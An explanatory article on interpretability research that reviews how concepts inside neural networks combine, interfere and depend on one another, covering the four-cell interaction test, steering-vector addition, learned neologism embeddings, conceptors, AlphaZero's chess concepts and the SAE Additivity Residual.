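# How concepts inside a neural network combine, interfere and depend on one another, and how these relations are tested

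## What is a concept in a model, and what relations can hold between two of them?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Much of their effort goes into finding concepts. Here, a concept is a property or idea that a person or a method has identified in a model, such as that a text is in Spanish, that a statement is true, or that an answer should be short. Researchers usually find concepts one at a time, and they know much less about how concepts relate: whether two of them combine predictably, whether one disturbs another, and whether one needs another, either while the model runs or while it learns.

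### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one position in the input (roughly, one word). A list of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions. A feature is a component of the activations, usually a direction in that space, that researchers take to represent a concept. If a model has a direction for Spanish, the activations for Spanish words lie further along it than those for English words.

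The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as a sum. For an input x, the activation is approximately

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d,

where each ρ(x) is the degree to which x has some property, such as being written in French, and each w is the direction for that property. Under this hypothesis an activation is a pile of arrows laid end to end, one for each property that the input has.

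Researchers find features with probes and sparse autoencoders, and test them with steering and ablation. To build a probe for truth, for example, they collect a model's activations on statements they know to be true or false, then fit a simple classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't need to choose a concept in advance; they label each feature afterward by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding the direction for Spanish may turn an English answer into a Spanish one. Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution to measure what changes, such as whether a model without its "Paris" feature still completes "The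 city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France".

Concepts and features do not match one to one. Spanish, for example, may correspond to a whole set of directions that are active in Spanish text and encode different aspects of the language (*Adversarial Concept Search*, 2026). Even a clearly labelled feature can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. They had expected that a feature for stable information, such as Paris, might have similar effects everywhere, while the effects of a feature that supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, would vary with the word. Features for facts did have more orderly effects, but few features of either kind pushed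 the output in one consistent direction. The result of a test on two concepts therefore applies only to the features used to represent them and the contexts in which they were tested.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, in which two features are stored in one number. Let the features be "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", and let the number be the first minus the second. It is +1 for a French text that doesn't mention a dog, −1 for a text in another language that does, and 0 when neither property is present. A decoder that treats positive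 numbers as French and negative numbers as dogs is right in these three cases, but it misses both features in a French text that mentions a dog, because they cancel to 0. If each property occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, the two features can share one number with an error in only one text out of ten thousand.

A linear probe does far worse on the same number. Even the best one recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, so a weak probe result does not show that a concept is absent.

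### Four places where a relation can appear

Two concepts can be related geometrically, when their directions overlap or point opposite ways. They can also be related across data, when both features tend to be active on the same inputs (co-activation). Their relation is causal when changing one alters how a change in the other affects the output. They can also be related through training, when learning one helps or hinders learning the other. Geometry is usually the easiest of these to measure, but a relation of one kind does not imply a relation of any other kind.

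Two features can have overlapping directions without ever being active together. The number that stores French and dogs gives them exactly opposite directions, but this would cause no error if no French text ever mentioned a dog. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, call such an overlap unrealised. Their measure of interference depends on how often and how strongly two features are active together, as well as the angle between them. Features can also be active together often without overlapping, as an experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months of the year. The correlations stayed the same, but the arrangement of the 12 directions changed with the number of dimensions available. With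 fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs. As the number approached twelve, the directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

A relation in the data may not exist in the model, and whether it does can depend on how much room the model has to represent concepts. In a larger autoencoder, which compressed 10,000 words of Wikipedia text into 1,000 dimensions, the same researchers did find a circle of months, with "Christmas" close to "December". The overlap was useful here because the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

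Features that add together in an activation may not have additive effects on the model's output. An SAE writes an activation as a sum of features, but Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) point out in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that later computation can make the effects of those features "reinforce, suppress, or depend on one another". Even for a single concept, a feature's alignment with the concept's direction is some evidence of its influence on the output, but a poor guide to which features matter most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, and ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Ablating features that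 ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

Two features can also be causally related even if no ordinary input activates them together. A researcher who steers a model with both at once may well find a strong joint effect. This effect is a real property of the network, but it may not play a part in anything the network does in ordinary use.

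Two concepts can also be related by how learning one affects learning the other. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) compares models that learned a set of concepts alongside highly related ones with models that learned them alongside weakly related ones. The first group scored 57.5 percent on the study's test and the second scored 75.9 percent. Similar concepts apparently interfered with each other during learning, but this does not show whether a trained model uses one to compute the other.

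A relation that holds in the world may not hold between a model's concepts. An uncle is a parent's brother, but a network can fit every training fact about parents, brothers and uncles without learning that connection. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) shows how this can happen. If the network sees the chain from child to parent to parent's brother only in some families, and facts about uncles only in others, the training data don't determine whether "uncle" is the composition of "parent" and "brother".

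The reverse mistake is to infer a connection that the model lacks. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. An added neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A search method that can choose any direction for an intervention then picks one halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Copying the value along the chosen direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man changes the verb from "is" to "are". Anyone who saw only the intervention would conclude that the model derives the verb's number from the subject's gender.

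### Composition, interference, dependence and prerequisites

"Composition" has two senses in this literature. Concepts can be joint properties of one output, as when a user asks for an answer that is both short and numerical. Both concepts then affect the same few words and can conflict. Concepts can also be successive steps, as in finding the birth year of a book's author, where the model has to identify the author first. Each step uses the result of the one before it, so an early error carries through to the later steps. A model might be good at one kind of composition and bad at the other.

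Interference occurs when one feature disturbs how another is represented or read because their directions overlap. The French text about a dog is an extreme case, since the disturbance wipes out both features.

One concept has a run-time dependence on another when, on a given input, the model uses the second to compute the first or to let the first have its effect. For example, if a model is asked when a book's author was born and finds the year by first identifying the author, the year depends on the author at run time. A model that has memorised the year together with the book's title gives the same answer without this dependence, so correct answers alone don't show whether the dependence exists.

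One concept can be a prerequisite for learning another. *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026) defines a set of concepts as a prerequisite for some content when acquiring the set makes that content learnable where it wasn't before. Its example is calculus, which is out of reach for a learner who would have to take in function notation, limits and algebra all at once. Knowledge-space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, had already described a subject by which items must be learned before others. For neural networks, it is often more realistic to use a weaker definition, in which learning the earlier concept only reduces the training needed for the later one. The opposite relation is learning interference, where a model learns one concept less well because it trains on another at the same time or afterwards.

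A network may need one concept to learn another but stop depending on the first once it has learned the second, just as children who learn to add by counting on their fingers later add without counting.

### The four-cell test

For causal effects on the output there is a simple test, and it comes from medicine. Choose a number that describes the output, such as the score that the model gives to a certain answer. Measure it with neither concept present, with A alone, with B alone and with both. The interaction contrast is then

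both − A alone − B alone + neither.

Epidemiologists use this formula for two risk factors of a disease, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies it to trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. The formula equals zero exactly when the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

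| Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Additive |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | +4 | Synergy |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | Redundancy |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | +3 | B acts only if A is present |

In the additive row, A adds 2 and B adds 3, whether or not the other is present. In the synergy row, each concept has its own effect, and their joint effect exceeds the sum of the two by 4. In the redundancy row, either concept alone produces the full effect, and adding the second changes nothing. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) notes that two features can each look important alone but be redundant together, or look weak alone but predict strongly together.

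The last row is a dependence, since B does nothing alone but adds 3 when A is present. Every positive contrast counts as synergy by definition, so neither its sign nor its size can distinguish two concepts that each work alone and strengthen each other from a concept that works only through another. If the last row were 0, 2, 0, 6, its contrast would be +4, the same as in the synergy row. Outputs of 0, 0, 0, 4 also give +4, although neither concept does anything without the other. Negative contrasts have the same problem. Outputs of 0, 3, 0, 0 give −3, like the redundancy row, but here B cancels A. All four cells need to be reported because the contrast alone does not distinguish these cases.

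Even the full table covers only part of run-time dependence. It can show that B needs A to have its effect on the output, but not whether the model uses A to compute B. Testing that requires removing A inside the model and checking whether B's feature still becomes active.

Ablation studies usually report how far the output drops when something is removed. In those terms, the contrast is the drop from removing A, plus the drop from removing B, minus the drop from removing both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The study removes attention heads rather than concepts, but the same reasoning applies. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Three heads are mainly responsible for choosing the name,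 and eight others can stand in for them. Removing the three main heads lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, out of 2.57. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, while the drops from removing each of the eleven separately add up to 0.67. The joint drop is larger than the sum, which indicates redundancy.

Whether researchers find an interaction between two concepts can depend on the scale they use and on which concepts they manipulate. Suppose the output is 1 with neither concept, 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 6 with both. The contrast is +2, which is an interaction on an additive scale. There is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, because A doubles the output and B triples it, each regardless of the other. Researchers must choose a scale when they study language models, since they can measure an output as a probability or as the logarithm of one. *Causal inference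 and effect estimation using observational data* separates interaction, the joint effect of two causes, from effect modification, where the effect of one cause differs between groups. Ablating a "short answer" feature in Spanish texts and then in English ones would be a study of effect modification. It would not show that the model's Spanish feature is responsible for the difference, since Spanish and English texts differ in many other ways. To show that, researchers would have to manipulate both features.

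The test is simple, but tables of results for thousands of pairs of concepts do not exist, mainly because the field has built its methods around single concepts. Ma and colleagues note that the standard evaluations of SAEs cover how well the features reconstruct activations, how sparse they are and how easily people can interpret them, but not whether separately characterised features can be combined in a joint explanation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" up to an account that predicts what the network will do under new interventions, but no level concerns the joint effect of two particular features. The number of pairs is also an obstacle, since the SAEs that Hoang and colleagues studied have about 65,000 features for one layer, which makes about two billion pairs.

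Interactions also affect methods that test one component at a time. Activation patching, the usual way to measure a component's importance, replaces its activation with the one from a different input and records how the output changes. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured change includes an interaction, the four-cell contrast between the component and everything in the model that bypasses it. The interaction hardly matters when the two inputs differ by a single word. On one such task, about grammar, component rankings with and without the interaction had a correlation of 0.996. On the task with two names, in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. The interaction is also why the backup heads in GPT-2 small look unimportant under patching. Researchers found them only by removing combinations of heads, guided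 by a prior guess about what the heads were for.

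## Can concepts be combined by adding or joining their representations?

If a network represents concepts as directions and adds them together, researchers should be able to combine concepts by addition too. For example, to get a short answer in Spanish, they would add a vector for short answers and a vector for Spanish to the model's activations. This works for some pairs of concepts if researchers tune each vector separately. It fails for other pairs, sometimes because one of the vectors doesn't work reliably even by itself. Combining concepts can fail for other reasons when the model has to use them in successive steps, rather than as joint properties of one output.

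### Adding steering vectors

A common recipe for a steering vector is contrastive activation addition. Researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as a short and a long answer to the same question, and average the differences between their activations. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes rotating activations as an alternative to plain addition, gives the formula for adding several vectors at once:

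h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_Kv_K.

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the steered one, each v is the vector for one concept, and each α is the strength at which researchers add that vector. For h′ to produce every property, each vector must work when added alone on that input, the vectors must not cancel one another, and later layers must respond to each vector regardless of the others. The four-cell test checks this last condition, which the linear representation hypothesis doesn't guarantee.

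Even single steering vectors fail fairly often. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied from input to input and was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable when the activation differences in the training pairs pointed in similar directions and the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Vectors made for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. So a concept doesn't have just one steering vector, and the angle between the vectors for two concepts depends partly on the prompts used to make them.

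Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. For each dataset, they divided the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups of examples by the spread within the groups. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the steering vector shifted the model's multiple-choice answers. They then built artificial activations from features they chose, so they knew the target concept's true direction. The ratio was higher when the steering vector was closer to the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), but it had no relation to the largest overlap between any two features (−0.01). A vector may therefore fail because it poorly estimates its concept's direction. However, these correlations do not show that better separation causes better steering.

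A vector can also work on one input and fail on another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that concepts must overlap when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. A vector for one concept then carries parts of others, which help or hinder the steering depending on what the input already contains.

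Gao and colleagues measured the shift in activations that each prompt needs to express a concept by comparing the plain prompt with the same prompt plus an instruction to express that concept. Prompts with similar shifts did not need more similar amounts of steering before the concept appeared (a correlation of −0.034 in Gemma-2B-IT, a 2024 model). When the researchers kept only the part of the steering vector that lay along a prompt's own shift, the text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also took more steering to appear.

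Some vectors change the activations as intended but barely affect the text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two reasoning models toward 53 mathematical concepts. The internal readout of the concept moved in the intended direction for 48 of them in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. But in the smaller model, the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. The paper predicted weak effects because mathematical concepts are rigid, in that a text about prime numbers can hardly become more about them, whereas an emotion can always be expressed more intensely. If neither of two vectors changes the text alone, adding them is a weak test of how the concepts combine.

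When both vectors work on their own, the main concern is overlap. In *ORBIT*, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so they partly oppose each other, while "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. Adding two vectors of length 1 with cosine c moves the activation by 1 + c along each. "Concise" and "expert" therefore each get 0.55 times the intended push, and "casual" and "empathetic" each get 1.46 times. Adjusting the strength of one concept changes the push on the other, so with many concepts researchers have to search for a workable combination of strengths. Vectors also differ in length, and the longest one dominates unless researchers rescale them.

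One remedy is to subtract from the second vector the part that lies along the first:

v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁)v̂₁,

where v̂₁ is v₁ scaled to length 1. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes this among four ways to combine two traits. It gives the first concept its full push, but the second may pay for it. With a cosine of −0.45, the movement along the second concept's original direction falls from 0.55 to 0.35. This matters if the part that researchers subtracted carried some of the concept's meaning.

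Another approach is to learn vectors that hardly overlap. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) penalises overlap during training and adds a gate that applies each vector only to the activations that need steering. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for far more perpendicular vectors than anyone is likely to combine. The penalty still allows some overlap, because attributes with similar meanings may work better if they share part of a direction.

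Plain addition can also work without such a correction. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors disrupted each other in some earlier studies and combined with mild success in others, and that none of the studies isolated the cause. The paper first searched for the best layer and strength for each attribute separately, in four models, and then added the vectors at those settings. Vectors for different attributes, such as output language and conciseness, then combined reliably. They were also nearly perpendicular, so the result confirms the additive prediction where it should be easiest to satisfy. It doesn't show what would happen with a pair like "concise" and "expert".

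Overlap sometimes comes from the way researchers estimate directions. If most long-legged animals in a dataset also have long necks, the average difference between long-legged animals and the rest partly reflects neck length, and adding a separate direction for long necks counts neck length twice. *ConceptBasis* (2026) tested this in a model that matches images with text, by adding ten attribute directions and using the sum to search 278 images. With directions from simple group averages, the score for finding a right image among the top five results was 0.572. It rose to 0.822 when the model was trained directly on combinations and each direction captured one attribute's effect with the others held fixed. The typical overlap between directions fell from 0.171 to 0.104. Because the training and the estimation changed together, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. The paper's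 own method cut the overlap further, to 0.057, but the paper notes that training on combinations can succeed without separating the directions that far.

Adding a vector can also switch a model from one combination of concepts to another. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) made vectors for 36 coloured shapes, such as a blue triangle, and used them to change models' descriptions of images. A trial succeeded if the description included the new object, left out the old one and still described a third object correctly. Vectors from average activations succeeded 78 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 75 percent in a Gemma model, while vectors from ordinary probes almost never did. The paper suggests that these models bind colour to shape additively. However, each vector stood for a whole coloured shape. To show that "blue" plus "triangle" gives a blue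 triangle, researchers would have to build the vector from separate colour and shape vectors.

### Teaching a model new words

Researchers can also teach a model a new word for each concept and let the model combine the concepts, rather than adding vectors themselves. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added invented words to the model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words, the lists of numbers the model takes in for each word. Each training example contained a question, a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, an answer with the desired property, and an ordinary answer for contrast.

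When used alone, the new word closed at least 95 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples for six of seven simple concepts, including flattery and single-sentence answers. For the seventh, long answers, it closed 36 percent. Requests that combined two of these words, such as one for a flattering single sentence, also worked quite well, even though the researchers had trained each word separately.

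They then tried three competing concepts, "short", "numerical" (containing more numbers) and "likely" (given a higher probability than a reference answer by Gemini, a stronger model). Gemini answered a set of questions and edited its answers to make them shorter or more numerical. For "likely", the researchers sampled many answers and kept those with a high enough probability. They also checked each answer for the other properties, so a short answer that was also likely served as an example for "short", for "likely" and for "short, likely". They trained the three embeddings together, using requests that contained one of the words alone and requests that combined it with another.

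The researchers tested every subset of the three words and compared the results with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains five examples of the requested combination. The table gives the percentage of answers with each property, first for the new words and then for few-shot prompting.

| Requested | Short | Numerical | Likely | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 73.6 / 92.2 | 33.3 / 54.3 | 72.2 / 52.3 | 0.736 / 0.922 |
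| Numerical | 4.7 / 11.6 | 96.9 / 97.7 | 10.2 / 20.3 | 0.969 / 0.977 |
| Likely | 62.8 / 47.3 | 28.7 / 26.4 | 66.7 / 28.1 | 0.667 / 0.281 |
| Short, numerical | 39.5 / 41.9 | 89.1 / 89.1 | 55.1 / 21.7 | 0.548 / 0.570 |
| Short, likely | 65.9 / 82.9 | 14.7 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 60.5 | 0.697 / 0.699 |
| Numerical, likely | 3.9 / 6.2 | 76.7 / 96.1 | 24.4 / 10.9 | 0.370 / 0.195 |
| All three | 38.8 / 40.3 | 46.5 / 86.8 | 67.2 / 24.2 | 0.482 / 0.387 |

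When all three concepts were requested, the new words had a goal score of 0.482 and few-shot prompting had 0.387. This score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the requested concepts, so it stays low if any one rate is low. It doesn't measure how often a single answer met all three requests. Based on the separate rates, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 38.8 percent with the new words and from 0 to 24.2 percent with few-shot prompting. Because these ranges overlap, the higher score doesn't establish that the new words met the full request more often.

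The limits are tighter for "short" and "numerical" together, where between 28.6 and 39.5 percent of answers must have had both properties. If each word had kept the success rate it had alone and the two had worked independently, the share would have been 71 percent. Most of the loss is in "short", which succeeded 73.6 percent of the time alone and 39.5 percent when paired with "numerical". In the four-cell test for shortness, the contrast is 39.5 − 73.6 − 4.7, or −38.8, plus the percentage of short answers with neither request. Hewitt and colleagues don't report that percentage, but unless it is at least 38.8, the two requests interact negatively.

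Two concepts can combine badly because of what they mean, even when the model represents each of them well. Shorter answers have less room for numbers, which is why Hewitt and colleagues chose this pair, and this is a simpler explanation for the result than interference between the two embeddings inside the model. Few-shot prompting uses no new embeddings, yet with it the score for "short" fell even further, from 92.2 to 41.9 percent.

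"Likely" seems to depend heavily on "short". Asking for a short answer produced likely answers 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent when asking for a likely one. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that "likely" picked up part of its meaning from short answers that were also likely. When they requested "numerical" and "likely", only 3.9 percent of answers were short, so they argue that the model doesn't simply shorten its answers to make them likely. But only 24.4 percent of the answers to that request were likely. Adding "short" to the request raised the rate of likely answers to 67.2 percent and cut that of numerical ones from 76.7 to 46.5 percent. With all three words, at least 28 percent of answers were likely without being short, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

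### Conceptors

A steering vector reduces a concept to one direction, although people can express a concept such as positive sentiment in many ways. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a conceptor, which is a matrix that filters activations. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 for a different kind of neural network. A conceptor preserves the directions in which a concept's activations are large and weakens the others, so it represents the concept as a subspace that includes directions to varying degrees.

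To build one, researchers collect N activations x for texts that express the concept. For sentiment, these include both positive and negative texts. They average the products xxᵀ to get a matrix R, and the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, and α is now a setting called the aperture. If the activations have a mean square of σ along one of R's principal directions, the conceptor multiplies that component by σ/(σ + α⁻²). This factor, the gain, lies between 0 and 1. A larger aperture lets more through.

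Conceptors can be combined with operations named after those of logic:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

In a two-dimensional example with α = 1, the activations for concept A have a mean square of 4 along both the horizontal and vertical axes, so A's gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 along each. The activations for concept B have a mean square of 4 horizontally but only 0.25 vertically, so B's gains are 0.8 and 0.2.

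| Filter | Horizontal gain | Vertical gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| NOT B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A AND B | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| A OR B | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| A AND NOT B | 0.19 | 0.67 |

A AND B mainly keeps the horizontal direction, which the two concepts share, while A AND NOT B mainly keeps the vertical direction, which belongs to A. If A's gains were 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the concepts would share almost nothing, and A AND B would have a gain of only 0.19 in both directions.

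The names AND and OR can mislead, because AND selects what two representations have in common, which isn't the same as selecting texts that express both concepts. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, the activation for a text with both properties is the sum of a vector along each direction. AND removes most of that activation because the two representations share neither direction. OR keeps it, but also keeps the activations of texts with only one of the properties.

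Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested how these operations affect the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 2024 model. They wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one option that fitted both concepts, one that fitted only the first, one that fitted only the second, and one that was neutral. They measured the overlap between two concepts as the average squared cosine between their main directions, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The overlap was about 0.19 between political leaning and sentiment, and about 0.50 between stance on abortion and stance on LGBTQ rights.

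They expected AND to work better for the second pair, but the results hardly show this. AND raised the probability of the option that fitted both concepts from 0.26 to 0.32 for the first pair and from 0.29 to 0.34 for the second, though for the first pair the model didn't choose that option more often. The operation that keeps one concept and suppresses the other had clearer effects. For abortion without LGBTQ rights, the probability of the abortion-only option rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of the LGBTQ-only option fell from 0.31 to 0.22. For sentiment without politics, the sentiment-only option rose from 0.27 to 0.33. These results come from the best settings for each method, on two pairs of concepts in one small model. The test didn't include adding two steering vectors, so we can't tell from it whether conceptors combine concepts better than addition does.

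In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between concepts in five models, using the 20 leading directions of each concept. Sentiment and the expression of depression overlapped most, by 0.22 to 0.33 depending on the model. Political stance overlapped with sentiment by only 0.04 to 0.17 and with depression by 0.04 to 0.18. The larger overlap between sentiment and depression makes sense because depressed language is usually negative.

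The overlaps also determine how much of one concept's directions remains when researchers remove another's. Deleting sentiment's 20 directions leaves 66.8 to 77.9 percent of the squared length of depression's directions, and deleting depression's directions leaves the same share of sentiment's. Deleting the political directions leaves 81.8 to 96.5 percent of sentiment's or depression's. These percentages are one minus the overlap, so they don't add independent evidence. They also describe only geometry, since the study didn't test how a model writes about depression after losing its sentiment directions.

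It did test single conceptors on generated text, where a filter with only one direction did about as well as the full one. As rated by a judge model, the one-direction filter strengthened the intended property in 50 percent of responses, the full filter in 47 percent, and ordinary addition of a steering vector in 13 percent. Asking for the property in the prompt worked in 74 percent. The filters' advantage over addition may therefore come from filtering activations rather than from representing a concept with many directions.

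### How AlphaZero combines chess concepts

Some researchers suspect that a model's skill lies partly in how it combines familiar concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for chess concepts that people lack. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which the activations were higher in AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves than in inferior alternatives. They kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games.

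Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. They tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves.

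In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing White, combines two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece, in an unusual way. It moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. Several moves later, it gives up its queen for less valuable pieces. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but here AlphaZero continues developing its pieces, and the plan works only because of the earlier pawn move.

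From such cases, Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero can combine concepts more freely than grandmasters because it lacks their learned habits about which concepts usually matter in which positions. The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), presents this difference as speculation and leaves the relations among concepts within a plan to future work. The puzzle scores measure how often grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, not how they or AlphaZero combined concepts to find them. The 2025 version also links the discovered concepts to known ones, such as control of space, in a graph. But the strength of each link depends partly on how often the two concepts occur together, which doesn't show that AlphaZero uses them jointly to choose a move.

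## Is the joint effect of concepts the sum of their separate effects?

The four-cell test handles two concepts at a time, but a model has many features active at once, and the interaction between two can depend on which others are active. Sixteen features form 65,536 subsets, so researchers test a random sample and check how well a simple formula predicts the rest. Adding up the features' separate effects predicts their joint effect well in the later layers of a language model, less well in early layers, and poorly for combinations of steering vectors.

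### The SAE Additivity Residual

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues introduced the SAE Additivity Residual, the share of a model's response to combinations of features that the features' separate effects do not explain. For each prompt, they take the 16 SAE features with the largest activations at one position. They keep each feature with probability 1/2, subtract the contributions of the others, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE does not reconstruct. Then they run the remaining layers and record a score, such as the model's margin for the correct verb form. They repeat this for 384 random subsets.

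They fit a formula to 256 of these subsets:

score ≈ c + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₆z₁₆,

where each z is 1 if the subset includes that feature and 0 if it doesn't. A more detailed formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs. The residual is the share of the variance in the score that a formula fails to predict on the other 128 subsets. If the first-order residual, the one for individual effects only, is 0.05, then individual effects predict 95 percent of the variance.

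Suppose the output is z₁ + z₂ + 2z₁z₂. Adding the first feature raises the output by 1 if the second is absent and by 3 if the second is present, for an average of 2. The same is true of the second feature. The best additive formula is therefore −0.5 + 2z₁ + 2z₂.

| z₁ | z₂ | Output | Additive formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
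| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The output has a variance of 2.25, and the errors have a mean square of 0.25. Individual effects therefore explain 2 of the 2.25 units of variance, and the first-order residual is 0.25/2.25, or 1/9.

The exclusive-or function, z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present. Adding a feature raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so its average effect is zero. The individual effects therefore explain none of the variation in the output, and the residual is 1. The interaction contrast is the same size in both examples, +2 in the first and −2 in the second, but the residual differs because it measures how large interactions are relative to the features' other effects.

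Ma and colleagues prove an exact link between the residual and interactions. If each feature stays with probability p, independently of the others, the residual of the best formula with terms for up to r features is

SAR_r = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average Δ_B)² / V.

The sum runs over every set B of more than r features, |B| is the number of features in B, and V is the variance of the score. For a pair, Δ_B is the four-cell contrast, averaged over all subsets of other features that might be present. In the example above, the contrast is 2 and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the interaction contributes (1/4)² × 2² = 0.25, as in the table.

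The first-order residual is zero exactly when the effects are additive on the tested subsets. The formula squares each interaction, so the residual doesn't show whether an interaction is synergy or redundancy. The residual also depends on the probability of keeping each feature. If researchers kept each feature with probability 0.9, the residual for exclusive-or would be 0.22 rather than 1, because both features would usually be present and removing one would usually raise the output.

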